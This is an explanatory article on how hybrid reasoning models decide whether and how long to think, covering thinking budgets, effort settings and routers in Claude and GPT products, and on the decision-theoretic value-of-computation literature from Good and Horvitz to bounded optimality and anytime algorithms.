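# Do Reasoning Models Think When It Pays? Learned Thinking Budgets and the Value of Computation

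## Hybrid reasoning models and the choice to think

A hybrid reasoning model is a language model that can answer a prompt immediately or write out its reasoning first. Anthropic's Claude models choose between the two on each request, and OpenAI's reasoning models adjust the amount of reasoning to the task. More reasoning often improves the answer but always makes it slower and more expensive, so a model that chooses badly either wastes the user's time and money or makes an avoidable mistake.

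### Tokens, thinking and reward

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually short words or pieces of longer ones, and it writes them one at a time. Thinking, or deliberation, is text that the model generates to work on a problem before answering, and it is usually measured in tokens. It helps because the model can use each line of working when it writes the next. A model that answers in a single pass, as Anthropic's *Thinking* puts it, "has to get everything right on the first try". To find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, for example, a model that thinks can write down the remainders 147, 21 and 0 in turn and then read off the answer, 21. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* uses "reasoning" as a technical label for models that output such an intermediate trace and warns against assuming that they reason as people do.

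Developers teach this behaviour mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. The reward is often as simple as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, on mathematics or programming problems that software can check. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model this way, rewarding the final answer and a format that separated the working from it. DeepSeek did not grade the working, but R1 still learned to write explanations, backtrack and correct itself. The reward did not depend on how many tokens R1 used, which may partly explain Raschka's observation that R1 writes at length even on simple prompts. R1 also has no built-in way to turn the thinking off.

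Hybrid models came next. For Qwen3, Alibaba added a training stage that mixed examples containing full working with examples whose working section was empty. When a user sets a switch for a quick reply, the software inserts an empty working section at the start, and the model goes straight to the answer. The same weights support both behaviours, so someone or something has to choose between them for each prompt. If the model or a separate component learns to make that choice, the learned decision is called a gate.

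### What thinking costs

Providers charge for thinking tokens at the output rate, which is several times the input rate. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. In a sample bill in Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, 312 of the 348 output tokens were thinking, so about nine tenths of the output charge was for text the customer may never see. Anthropic returns at most a summary of the thinking, and recent Claude models return no summary unless the customer asks. OpenAI says its models use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. At Opus 5.5's rate, 300 thinking tokens cost 0.6 cents and 30,000 cost 60 cents.

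Thinking also takes time, since the model has to finish a stretch of reasoning before it can write the text that depends on it. It also takes up space in the context window, the most text a model can handle at once. Recent Claude models keep the thinking from earlier turns in the window, where it counts as input to each later request. A model can also reach its output limit while it is still thinking. OpenAI warns that a customer may then pay for the reasoning without receiving any visible answer, and recommends that customers who are starting out leave at least 25,000 tokens free for reasoning and output.

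### Four ways to set a thinking budget

A thinking budget is the amount of thinking a model does, or is allowed to do, on a prompt. Deployed products have set it in four ways.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, let customers set a thinking budget. According to *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, users could switch between immediate answers and an extended thinking mode, and programmers could allow up to 128,000 tokens of thinking, though the model treated the figure as a rough target. Whoever sets the budget has to guess how hard a prompt is before anyone has worked on it. A service that handles thousands of mixed requests would probably use one budget for all of them, too large for most and too small for a few. Anthropic's current models reject requests that set a token budget, and only older ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 still depend on it. *Adaptive thinking*,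 an AWS guide for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud, claims that letting the model decide reliably beats a fixed budget, but gives no figures.

An effort setting is a coarser control, with which the user picks a level and the model thinks more or less accordingly. OpenAI lists seven possible levels, from "none" to "max", and each model supports some of them. A level doesn't fix a token count, because OpenAI's models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks at the same level. Anthropic's *Effort* describes its version as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". In OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, the setting is a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's message. It works only because training has tied each level to a typical amount of thinking.

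With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI gave the choice to a separate router, which sent each ChatGPT prompt to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router chose based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the prompt, the need for tools and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI kept training the router on live signals: whether users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) promised that people would no longer need to choose the right model for a task, though Fortune (2025) reported that many customers blamed the router for a poor launch. Of the training signals, only measured correctness bears directly on whether thinking would have helped. A user who quickly gets a confident wrong answer may never notice the error, and so has no reason to switch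 models.

OpenAI has since changed how this choice is made several times. Willison, in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, inferred from OpenAI's wording that GPT-5.1 Instant had gained the ability to decide when to think, while the router stayed in place above it. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching Free and Go users to reasoning models, as Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* that a single model would give Plus and Pro subscribers both instant replies and deeper reasoning, with a slider to set how much the model thinks for each response.

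In adaptive thinking, the standard mode of the 2026 Claude models, the model that writes the answer also decides, based on each request, whether to think first. It may answer a simple factual question directly, while it thinks at length about a multistep mathematics problem. The effort setting shifts the threshold for thinking. At low effort Claude skips thinking on simple tasks, at high effort it thinks on most requests that would benefit, and at maximum effort it thinks most readily and with no limit on length.

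Anthropic also describes two patterns in Claude's thinking that depend more on where a request falls in a conversation than on its content. When Claude works with tools such as a search engine, it does most of its thinking on the first request after the user's message, and later requests that only process a tool's result may get none, even at the top effort levels. Thinking per request also tends to shrink as a conversation grows longer. Some of this is sensible, since earlier reasoning is often still in the context window and doesn't need repeating. But a hard new question is no easier late in a conversation, and Anthropic doesn't publish how often Claude thinks too little about such questions.

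### What current models do by default

The table gives the settings that Anthropic and OpenAI document for programmers who call their models directly.

| Model | Default effort | What the model does on simple tasks | Can the user turn thinking off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | High | May skip thinking | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | May skip thinking | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | High | May skip thinking | Only the thinking before the first answer or tool call, at high effort or below |
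| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Medium | May skip thinking | Yes, at high effort or below |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | Thinks less | No |

Anthropic's price list describes adaptive thinking as "always on" in Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, meaning that customers can't turn it off. The models can still answer without thinking, and Anthropic states that no effort level guarantees thinking on a given request. (AWS's guide still says that Claude always thinks at high effort and above, which no longer matches Anthropic's description.) OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, likewise don't accept the "none" setting.

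Users of the current Claude models can make thinking more or less likely but can't always force the choice. Raising the effort level or adding a sentence such as "Please think hard before responding" makes thinking more likely. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, an instruction to answer directly usually worked on Claude Fable 5.1, but in the company's tests it didn't stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. The guide tells customers to delete such instructions and lower the effort instead. Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* gives similar advice to users of the Claude app, who can't turn thinking off on the current models but can choose a lower effort level.

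ChatGPT has largely returned the decision about whether to think to its users. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, paying users pick Instant, Medium, High or, on some plans, Extra High, and people on the Free and Go plans press a "Think" button for harder questions. ChatGPT Business still has an automatic option, a setting that lets ChatGPT add thinking while the user has Instant selected. Users usually know how much a mistake would matter, but they may have little idea whether thinking would prevent one.

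These restrictions also limit what outsiders can find out. The direct way to learn whether a model chose well is a forced-mode comparison, which runs the same prompt with thinking on and with thinking off and compares the results. Customers can't do this on Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 because they can't turn thinking off. They still can on Haiku 5.5 and older models such as Claude Sonnet 5.

### One model, two prompts

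Suppose Claude Opus 5.5 receives two requests. The first is to convert 26.2 miles to kilometres. The second, in the style of a school mathematics competition, is to count the integers from 1 to 2026 that are the difference of the squares of two non-negative integers.

The conversion takes a single multiplication, which gives about 42.16 km. The competition problem takes several steps. A difference of two squares, a² − b², equals (a − b)(a + b), and those two factors are either both odd or both even. Every odd number and every multiple of 4 can therefore be written this way, but twice an odd number cannot. Of the numbers from 1 to 2026, 507 are twice an odd number, which leaves 1,519. A model that answers immediately has to reach 1,519 without writing out any of these steps.

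For a given model and prompt, the gain from thinking is the chance of a correct answer with thinking minus the chance without it. To use invented but plausible figures, suppose 300 tokens of thinking raise a model's accuracy on the conversion from 99% to 99.5%, and 6,000 tokens raise its accuracy on the competition problem from 40% to 95%. The gains are 0.5 and 55 percentage points. At $20 per million tokens, the thinking costs $0.006 on the conversion and $0.12 on the competition problem.

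Deciding whether thinking is worthwhile requires a rate for trading tokens, money or waiting time against correctness. If a correct answer is worth a dollar to the user, thinking about the competition problem adds 55 cents of expected value and costs 12 cents, so the model should think. Thinking about the conversion adds half a cent and costs 0.6 cents, so the model should answer at once, even though thinking would make it slightly more accurate. If the number is going into a flight plan and a correct answer is worth a thousand dollars, the model should think about the conversion too. The right choice therefore depends on the stakes as well as the prompt, and the model often lacks information about the stakes.

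Most people would make the same two choices without any arithmetic, because the conversion looks easy and the competition problem looks hard. A gate could also get this pair right without estimating any gain, if it had learned only to skip thinking on short everyday questions and to think on mathematical puzzles. Distinguishing such a gate from one that estimates the gain requires a prompt whose appearance is misleading. One example is "The temperature rose by 10 °C. How many degrees Fahrenheit did it rise?" The correct answer is 18, but a model that treats the question as an ordinary conversion of a 10 °C reading answers 50. If thinking would have caught the mistake, answering at once was a harmful skip, even though the question looked easy.

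According to Anthropic, a model with adaptive thinking is supposed to judge both how complex the input is and whether deeper reasoning would improve the answer. These judgments agree on most prompts, so everyday use gives little sign of whether the choice to think depends on how much thinking would help or only on how complex the prompt looks.

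## The value of computation

The calculations for the unit conversion and the competition problem are both examples of the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in the final decision from a further computation, minus the cost of that computation. It gives a standard for judging a gate's choices that doesn't depend on how hard a prompt looks. The idea grew out of the value of information, an older concept in decision theory that concerns gathering new evidence.

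### The value of information

Suppose a buyer is considering a used car that has a 70% chance of being sound. She would gain $2,000 by buying a sound car, lose $3,000 by buying a faulty one, and gain or lose nothing by walking away. If she has to decide now, she should buy, because she gains 0.7 × 2,000 − 0.3 × 3,000 = $500 on average. If a mechanic could first tell her for certain whether the car is sound, she would buy only a sound one, raising her average gain to 0.7 × 2,000 = $1,400. The mechanic's report is therefore worth up to $900 to her, all of it from the 30% of cases in which the report stops her from buying.

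If the inspection is free, she can't expect to lose by it, since she could ignore the report and buy anyway. The British statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, more generally, a person with consistent beliefs expects to decide at least as well after receiving free evidence as before, and better if there is any chance that the evidence will change the decision. Torsell (2024) points out in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that the Polish philosopher Hosiasson had made a similar argument in 1931. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, had already proved the result in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note that remained unpublished for decades.

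Unlike having a car inspected, working something out brings in no new evidence. The greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 follows from the two numbers, and the ideal reasoner of standard decision theory would know it at once, so thinking has no value for such a reasoner. In *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Eric Horvitz objected that classical uses of the theory assume enough computing power to find the best action, and so offer no way to compare a quick approximation with a slow exact answer. To put a value on thinking, one has to treat the result of a calculation as uncertain until it is finished. Good had already distinguished type I rationality, which ignores the time and effort of reasoning, from type II rationality, which takes them into account, in 1952, and he applied the distinction to computer chess in 1968.

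### The formula and the stopping rule

Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, developed the idea using the example of an automated assistant in an intensive-care unit. A 75-year-old patient suddenly has trouble breathing, and the assistant must decide whether to recommend a mechanical ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure and goes untreated, she may suffer cardiac arrest. If she is not in respiratory failure, the ventilator exposes her to a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. The assistant should recommend the ventilator if the probability of respiratory failure is above a threshold, which depends on how bad each mistake would be.

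Calculating that probability exactly is slow, but the assistant's method produces upper and lower bounds that tighten as it runs. In a test on a 37-variable model of intensive-care patients, the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds. After each round the assistant can compare the expected benefit of calculating further with the harm of delaying treatment, and it should act once the harm equals or exceeds the benefit.

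At Berkeley, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the same reasoning to games, treating computations as actions that a program chooses among, just as it chooses among moves. Russell's *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990) describes the resulting procedure, in which the program keeps performing the computation with the highest net value until none has a positive value, then plays the move that looks best. Russell and Wefald developed the general theory in an article, *Principles of Metareasoning*, and a book, *Do the Right Thing*, both from 1991. Metareasoning is reasoning about one's own reasoning, which in this theory means choosing computations.

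The value of a computation c to an agent with beliefs b is:

VOC(c, b) = E[ maxₐ′ E[U(a′) | b′] − maxₐ E[U(a) | b] ] − cost(c)

- b is the agent's current belief state, meaning the probabilities it assigns to everything that bears on the decision.
- c is a possible computation, such as one more simulation, one more position in a game or a stretch of thinking tokens.
- b′ is the belief state after the computation. The agent doesn't know in advance what b′ will be, but its current beliefs make some outcomes more likely than others.
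- a is an action the agent could take now, and a′ is an action it could take after the computation. For a language model the actions are the answers it could give.
- U(a) is the utility of an action, a number for how good the result would be. E[U(a) | b] is the average of that number, weighted by the probabilities in b, and maxₐ selects the action with the highest average.
- The outer E averages over all the belief states that the computation might produce.
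- cost(c) is the cost of the computation in the same units as U. The price of thinking converts tokens, money or seconds into those units.

Suppose an agent must answer A or B, thinks A is 70% likely to be right, and scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it answers now, its expected score is 0.70. It could first run a check that points to the right answer 90% of the time. The check will probably support A, and the agent will then answer A with more confidence. There is a 34% chance that the check supports B, in which case the agent's probability for B rises to about 79% and it switches. Its expected score with the check is 0.90 across both cases. If running the check deducts 0.05 from the score, the check's value is 0.90 − 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.15.

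The formula above implies a stopping rule. The agent repeatedly performs the computation with the highest value and updates its beliefs until no computation has a positive value, then takes the action that looks best. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) gives stopping a value of zero, so the agent continues only if some computation has a value above zero. The paper's definition also credits a computation with the benefit of later ones it leads to, which the formula leaves out. A gate that followed this rule would apply it before the first thinking token, and the thinking budget would be whatever the model had used when it stopped under the rule.

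When an answer improves smoothly with time, the rule gives an exact moment to stop. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, considered an answer whose value after t seconds is 1 − e^(−kt), where k sets how fast it improves, while each second of delay subtracts a fixed amount p. The agent should stop when another second would add less value than it subtracts, which happens at t = ln(k/p)/k. With k = 0.1 and p = 0.04, the best time to stop is 9.16 seconds. Doubling p cuts it to 2.23 seconds. Once p reaches 0.1, the agent should answer without thinking.

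### What the value depends on

A computation has value only if it might change the decision. In the example with answers A and B, suppose the available check is right 60% of the time instead of 90%. The agent would learn something from it, but even if the check supported B, the agent would still think A more likely, at about 61%. It would answer A whatever the check showed, so the check has no value on its own, even if it used no resources. The same situation comes up constantly in game programs. If one of the opponent's replies already makes a move worse than the best alternative, examining the other replies can't change the choice, and Russell's program assigns zero value to examining them.

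The ventilator case shows how much work this can save. Suppose that after 72 seconds the assistant has narrowed the probability of respiratory failure to between 0.50 and 0.75, and that treatment is justified above 0.20. It should recommend the ventilator immediately, since a more exact figure would lead to the same recommendation. One version of the full calculation had 144 subproblems, which would have taken nearly half an hour at 12 seconds each on a computer of the time. In tests, Horvitz and colleagues found that the treatment decision could be clear well before the calculation was complete.

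The available actions also affect which computations can change the decision. If a model may tell the user that it is unsure, thinking that raises its confidence from 55% to 95% can change what it writes, even though its preferred answer stays the same. That thinking has no value if only the final answer is scored.

Higher stakes made thinking worthwhile when the converted distance was going into a flight plan. In the ventilator case, the stakes also determine whether further calculation can change the decision. The threshold of 0.20 is right if failing to treat respiratory failure is four times as bad as ventilating needlessly. For a patient so frail that ventilating needlessly would be twice as bad as failing to treat, the threshold rises to about 0.67. That is inside the range from 0.50 to 0.75, so further calculation might reverse the recommendation for this patient but not for the first,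 even though the medical evidence and the calculation are the same for both.

Time pressure can also change which method of reasoning is best. Horvitz compared a method that improves its answer quickly at first with one that starts more slowly but eventually does better. The slower method had the higher value when delay did little harm, but the faster one did when the patient's condition became more urgent. If the patient's blood pressure suddenly collapsed, a stored rule that needs almost no computation might be better than either.

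The value of computation also depends on the agent, because the formula compares thinking with the best action that agent could take without it. On the competition problem about differences of two squares, someone who remembers the answer gains nothing by working it out, and neither does someone who can't do algebra, but a competent student may gain a lot. So knowing only that a problem is "hard" or "mathematical" isn't enough to tell whether a particular model should think about it.

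The value of computation is an expectation, so a good choice can turn out badly. Suppose an agent's immediate answers are right 99% of the time, a correct answer is worth 1, and a check that always finds the right answer costs 0.02. Over 1,000 questions, answering immediately produces 990 correct answers. Checking everything produces 1,000, but the checks cost 20, for a net value of 980. Never checking is therefore the better policy, even though it leads to ten harmful skips, which are mistakes that a check would have prevented. Conversely, an agent that should have checked may guess correctly. Judging whether a gate chooses well therefore requires results from many prompts, along with the cost of thinking.

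### The agent's beliefs and the true frequencies

The formula computes every expectation from the agent's beliefs, so an agent with wrong beliefs can follow the stopping rule exactly and still choose badly. Suppose an agent is 99% sure of its answer, and a check with a cost of 0.02 would reveal the truth. By its own beliefs, the check is worth 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01, so the agent stops. But if agents this confident are right only 60% of the time, the check is actually worth an average of 0.40 − 0.02 = 0.38.

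The agent's choice to stop isn't irrational under decision theory, even though its confidence is at fault. As Russell and Subramanian explain in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the classical standard takes expectations according to the agent's own beliefs, so it doesn't require the agent to know everything. For a user who wants correct answers, though, the value that matters is calculated from true frequencies. Callaway and colleagues note that the payoff an agent expects when it stops thinking matches the true payoff on average if its model of the world is unbiased. A language model's confidence gives at best its own estimate of what thinking is worth, but repeating a forced-mode comparison over many prompts gives an estimate of the true gain.

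Underconfidence leads to wasted thinking. If an agent is only 70% sure of answers that are right 99.5% of the time, it values the check at 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28, while the true value is 0.005 − 0.02 = −0.015.

An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 99% of the answers it is 99% sure of are correct. Calibration removes the error in the 60% example, but it doesn't guarantee good choices on individual questions. Suppose an agent is 99% sure of its answers to 1,000 questions. It is always right on 975 of them and right 60% of the time on the other 25, which it can't tell apart from the rest. It gets 990 right, so it is perfectly calibrated, and on average a check isn't worth the 0.02 penalty. But checking one of the 25 would gain 0.40 − 0.02 = 0.38, so an agent that could recognise them would gain 25 × 0.38 = 9.5 by checking only those. A gate whose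 confidence is right on average may therefore still fail to find the prompts that are worth checking.

The same qualification applies to Good's theorem about free evidence. By the agent's own beliefs, a free computation can't make the decision worse on average, because the agent expects to interpret the result correctly. But an error in a language model's working can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, which is called damage. If this happens often enough on some type of prompt, the gain from thinking on those prompts is negative even before counting the tokens.

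### The cost of deciding whether to think

The main objection to this standard is that working out the value of a computation is itself a computation, and may use more resources than it saves. In the example above, an agent could gain 9.5 by checking only the 25 misleading questions. If it loses 0.01 per question working out which ones deserve a check, it loses 10 by searching all 1,000, and would do better to answer everything immediately. Calculating first whether the search is worthwhile doesn't solve the problem, because that calculation also uses resources, and so does deciding whether to perform it. Horvitz acknowledged this infinite regress in 1987 and expected that designers would often have to cut it off with limits found by experiment or rule of thumb.

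Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015), analysed the problem for agents that plan as they go, such as a Mars rover deciding how long to plan while a sandstorm approaches. They proved that choosing optimally between planning and acting is at most polynomially harder than the planning itself. The extra work is still substantial, though, and the rover would have to do it while the storm came closer. Their proof also relies on running the planner to the end to see what it would have recommended at every stage. Unless the rover somehow knew in advance how its planning would go, it would have to finish planning before it could decide whether to plan. Lin and colleagues concluded that optimal metareasoning is impractical in general and turned to approximations.

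The objection is weaker when the estimate takes little computation. Horvitz and Breese included the time spent finding the stopping time in the total. In their example it was a hundredth of a second, because the formula needs only the rate of improvement and the penalty for delay, though someone has to know both beforehand. Russell's Othello program made its estimates with tables prepared in advance. It beat a standard six-move-deep search six games to two while examining about 76,000 positions to the other program's 4.6 million. That is a very small number of games, and the position counts leave out the time spent choosing positions, but examining one-sixtieth as many positions leaves plenty of room for that overhead.

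Russell and Subramanian answered the objection at a more basic level, with a standard called bounded optimality, a term that Horvitz had already used in 1987. Choosing the ideal computations takes time, so a standard that requires them asks for something no real program can do. Bounded optimality requires only the best program among those that the agent's machine can run:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l in L_M

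Here M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, **E** is the range of situations the agent may face, with a probability for each, and V is the average utility that program l achieves in those situations when run on M. Time the program spends deciding whether to think lowers V just as any other delay does. The regress ends because a designer or a training process selects the program beforehand, so the agent never has to justify it. A crude rule of thumb can be bounded-optimal if every more careful program would lose more utility through delay than it gained from better decisions.

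Russell and Subramanian showed that when every second of delay carries the same penalty, the best program built from a given collection of decision procedures runs only the one whose quality minus time penalty is highest. Suppose that answering immediately is right 80% of the time and takes 1 second, brief thinking is right 90% of the time and takes 5 seconds, and long thinking is right 95% of the time and takes 30 seconds. At a penalty of 0.01 per second, their net values are 0.79, 0.85 and 0.65, so the best of the three is to think briefly on every question. A model with a gate is a fourth procedure. If it is right 93% of the time and takes 7 seconds on average, including the time the gate uses, its net value is 0.86, the highest of the four. The gate doesn't have to calculate anything resembling the formula for this to hold.

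In 1989, Horvitz and colleagues suggested working out control strategies offline and storing them for use when calculating on the spot would take too much computation. A learned gate does much the same, since training does the computation in advance and the model only has to apply what it has learned. Oh and Gobet (2025) describe in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* how some researchers have used the value of computation as a training reward for language models.

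Bounded optimality defines the best program without providing a way to find it. Russell and Subramanian gave the example of chess on a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory, for which a best program certainly exists but nobody could say which one it is. The standard also depends heavily on the mix of situations. In the example with 25 misleading questions in 1,000, a gate that skips thinking on all of them is right as long as recognising them takes 0.01 off the total per question. With 50 misleading questions, finding and checking them would add 19 to the total and take off 10, so the same gate would be a bad one.

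## Approximating the value of computation step by step

An agent can rarely calculate the exact value of a computation, because that value depends on what the agent would do next. For example, a first page of algebra may be useful only if a second page follows it, and whether to write the second depends on how the first turns out. An exact calculation has to cover every such possibility. Practical methods estimate the value instead, and a learned gate is one of them.

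### Deliberation as a sequence of decisions

In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) treated deliberation as a Markov decision process, in which an agent makes a series of choices. Each choice brings a positive or negative reward and leads to new states with known probabilities. The states usually describe the outside world, such as a robot's position, but in the metalevel version they describe how far the agent has got in its thinking.

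- A state is the list of results that the agent's computations have produced so far, which determines its beliefs. One extra state means that deliberation is over.
- In each state the agent can perform one of the available computations or stop.
- After a computation, the agent moves to a new state according to how likely each result is, given the earlier results.
- Every computation costs an amount c. Stopping earns the expected utility of the action that looks best at that point.

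A policy is a rule that picks a computation, or stopping, in every state. Its value is:

V = E[ maxᵢ μᵢ(S_N) − cN ]

Here N is the number of computations before the agent stops, S_N is the state in which it stops, and μᵢ(S_N) is the expected utility of action i in that state.

Callaway and colleagues use the example of an emergency manager who can run weather simulations before deciding which cities to evacuate ahead of a tornado. In their example, evacuating a city costs 1, and failing to evacuate a city that suffers serious damage costs 20. The manager starts with a 10% probability of serious damage, represented by tallies of 0.1 for damage and 0.9 for no damage, which together carry the weight of one simulation. Each simulation she runs adds 1 to the tally for its outcome. Suppose she is responsible for one city, each simulation costs 0.05, and she has time for at most two.

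| Simulations so far | Probability of serious damage | Expected cost of not evacuating | Cost of the best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2.00 | 1.00 (evacuate) |
| One, predicting damage | 55% | 11.00 | 1.00 (evacuate) |
| One, predicting no damage | 5% | 1.00 | 1.00 (either) |
| Two, both predicting no damage | 3.3% | 0.67 | 0.67 (don't evacuate) |

She can find the best policy by working backwards from the last decision. If one simulation has predicted no damage, stopping costs 1. A second simulation has a 95% chance of agreeing, so running it brings the average cost to 0.95 × 0.67 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 = 0.73, and she should run it. At the start, the first simulation has a 90% chance of predicting no damage and a 10% chance of predicting damage, in which case she should evacuate. Simulating therefore costs 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.05 = 0.81 on average, while evacuating immediately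 costs 1, so the best policy is to start simulating.

Working backwards gives exact answers, but the number of states grows very quickly. In one of the planning problems that Callaway and colleagues studied, the agent could uncover hidden rewards, each good or bad, before choosing a path. With 15 rewards, there are about 14 million possible states of knowledge, and the researchers could compute the best policy. With 31, there are about 600 trillion, and they didn't attempt the calculation because it would have taken much longer than six hours.

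Hay and colleagues also proved that the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by c. Certainty about the tornado would save the manager 0.9 on average, so even without the limit of two she should run no more than 18 simulations on average. But they showed that there may be no limit in an individual case. Suppose an agent compares an option that succeeds half the time with one that succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time. Simulated successes and failures of the uncertain option can keep cancelling out, and each tie leaves the agent with the beliefs it started with and the same reason to continue. The best policy will therefore occasionally use more computation on a decision than the decision was worth.

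### The myopic approximation

The most common approximation is myopic, meaning that the agent values each computation as if it were the last one it could perform. It therefore averages over the possible results of one step instead of over every possible sequence of steps.

In the tornado example, the myopic approximation fails at the first simulation. After a single simulation the manager can at best be indifferent between evacuating and not evacuating, so the simulation doesn't reduce her expected cost. Its myopic value is 0 − 0.05 = −0.05. A myopic manager therefore evacuates without simulating, at a cost of 1 instead of 0.81. But if someone gave her the first simulation for free and it predicted no damage, she would value the second at 0.32 − 0.05 = 0.27 and run it.

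A myopic rule can work for a language model only if it treats a whole stretch of thinking as one computation. On the competition problem about differences of two squares, a single token of thinking, or even the first line of algebra, almost never changes the answer. Under a rule that evaluated only the next token, the model would never begin to think.

If the agent's model of its computations is accurate, the myopic policy may stop too early but never continues too long. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the myopic policy chooses to compute, the best policy does too. They also proved that stopping is right if the myopic policy would stop now and in every state the agent could reach by computing further. The tornado example doesn't meet this condition, because the myopic manager would continue after one prediction of no damage.

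Hay and colleagues proposed a less short-sighted rule, the blinkered policy, which considers any number of further computations as long as they all concern the same action. They tested it on a choice among 25 options with unknown success rates, where each simulation carried a penalty, and measured how far each policy fell short of picking the best option without any penalty. The blinkered policy did clearly better than the others. Lowering the penalty eventually stopped helping the myopic policy, because it soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice.

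They also applied the theory to Go. They had no prior probabilities for the moves, so they used an upper bound on the value of simulating a move further. They built this into Pachi, a strong Go program, and let it save unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move on a small 9×9 board, their version won 64% of its games against the standard method for choosing simulations. They used trial games, not the theory, to set how much a simulation had to be worth for the program to run it.

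### Anytime algorithms and performance profiles

An agent can also use past experience of how quickly its answers improve. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, introduced the term anytime algorithm for a method that a user can interrupt at any point and still get a result, whose usefulness depends on how long the method has run. A performance profile records how good the result tends to be after each amount of time. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, define the best running time fixed in advance as:

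t* = argmaxₜ Σᵢ Pr(qᵢ | t) U(qᵢ, t)

Pr(qᵢ | t) is the probability of a result of quality qᵢ after time t, and U(qᵢ, t) is the utility of getting that result at that time. Often U is the value of the result minus a penalty for the time taken. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, each second reduces utility by 0.005, and past runs gave the following profile.

| Seconds of thinking | Chance of a correct answer | Cost of time | Net value |
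|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.73 |

The agent should think for 30 seconds. A myopic agent that considers ten seconds at a time would answer immediately, because the first ten seconds lower the net value from 0.50 to 0.47. Hansen and Zilberstein showed that the myopic rule is optimal if each step improves the answer by no more than the previous step, the penalty for each second of delay is at least as large as for the previous second, and applying the rule takes negligible time. The smooth curve that Horvitz and Breese used to derive a stopping time meets the first two conditions. But they had also described an algorithm for probabilistic inference whose results were expected to improve little at first and a lot later, as in the table.

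When progress varies from problem to problem, checking the result along the way works better than fixing the run time in advance. Hansen and Zilberstein do this with a profile that gives the probability of each later quality given the current one. They work backwards through it once, before any problem arrives, and store whether to stop or continue for every combination of quality and time. If checking itself takes a lot of computation, the stored policy also sets how long to run before the next check. The method assumes that future progress depends only on the quality of the current answer. Larson and Sandholm, in *Using performance profile trees to improve deliberation control*, relaxed this assumption by recording the paths of earlier runs, and made significantly better stopping decisions on two real-world problems.

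The agent also has to know how good its current answer is. Hansen and Zilberstein point out that this is often impossible. In the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, a program can measure its current route but can't determine how much longer it is than the shortest one without solving the problem. A language model similarly can't observe whether its draft answer is correct.

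Building a profile also takes a lot of work. It often means solving more than a thousand examples to completion, and the resulting average may not fit the problem at hand, according to *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, by Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein. They instead predicted each run's future performance from its own progress so far. On travelling-salesman problems with 50 to 90 cities, rules that looked ahead lost between 1% and 4% of the achievable utility, while myopic rules lost between 14% and 57%. Myopic rules lost much less on two scheduling problems, roughly 4% to 12%. Zilberstein's earlier *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (1996) surveyed the harder problem of controlling a system made up of several anytime algorithms.

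### The regress

The stored policies work because someone else has already done the planning. An agent that has to work out the best policy itself faces the regress Horvitz noticed. Lin and colleagues traced the regress to the agent having to decide how to divide its time between planning and metareasoning, which is itself a metareasoning problem one level up. They also proved that their metareasoning problem is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that computers can solve in polynomial time.

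Lin and colleagues avoided the regress by using a quick, myopic estimate. Their planner keeps an upper bound on the cost of each action, and the agent assumes that the next round of planning will lower each bound by no more than the last round did. They tested the method on a 100 × 100 grid with strong winds, where the agent's initial policy had about ten times the cost of the best one. The method beat even the best-tuned simple rules, such as planning for a fixed number of rounds and then acting.

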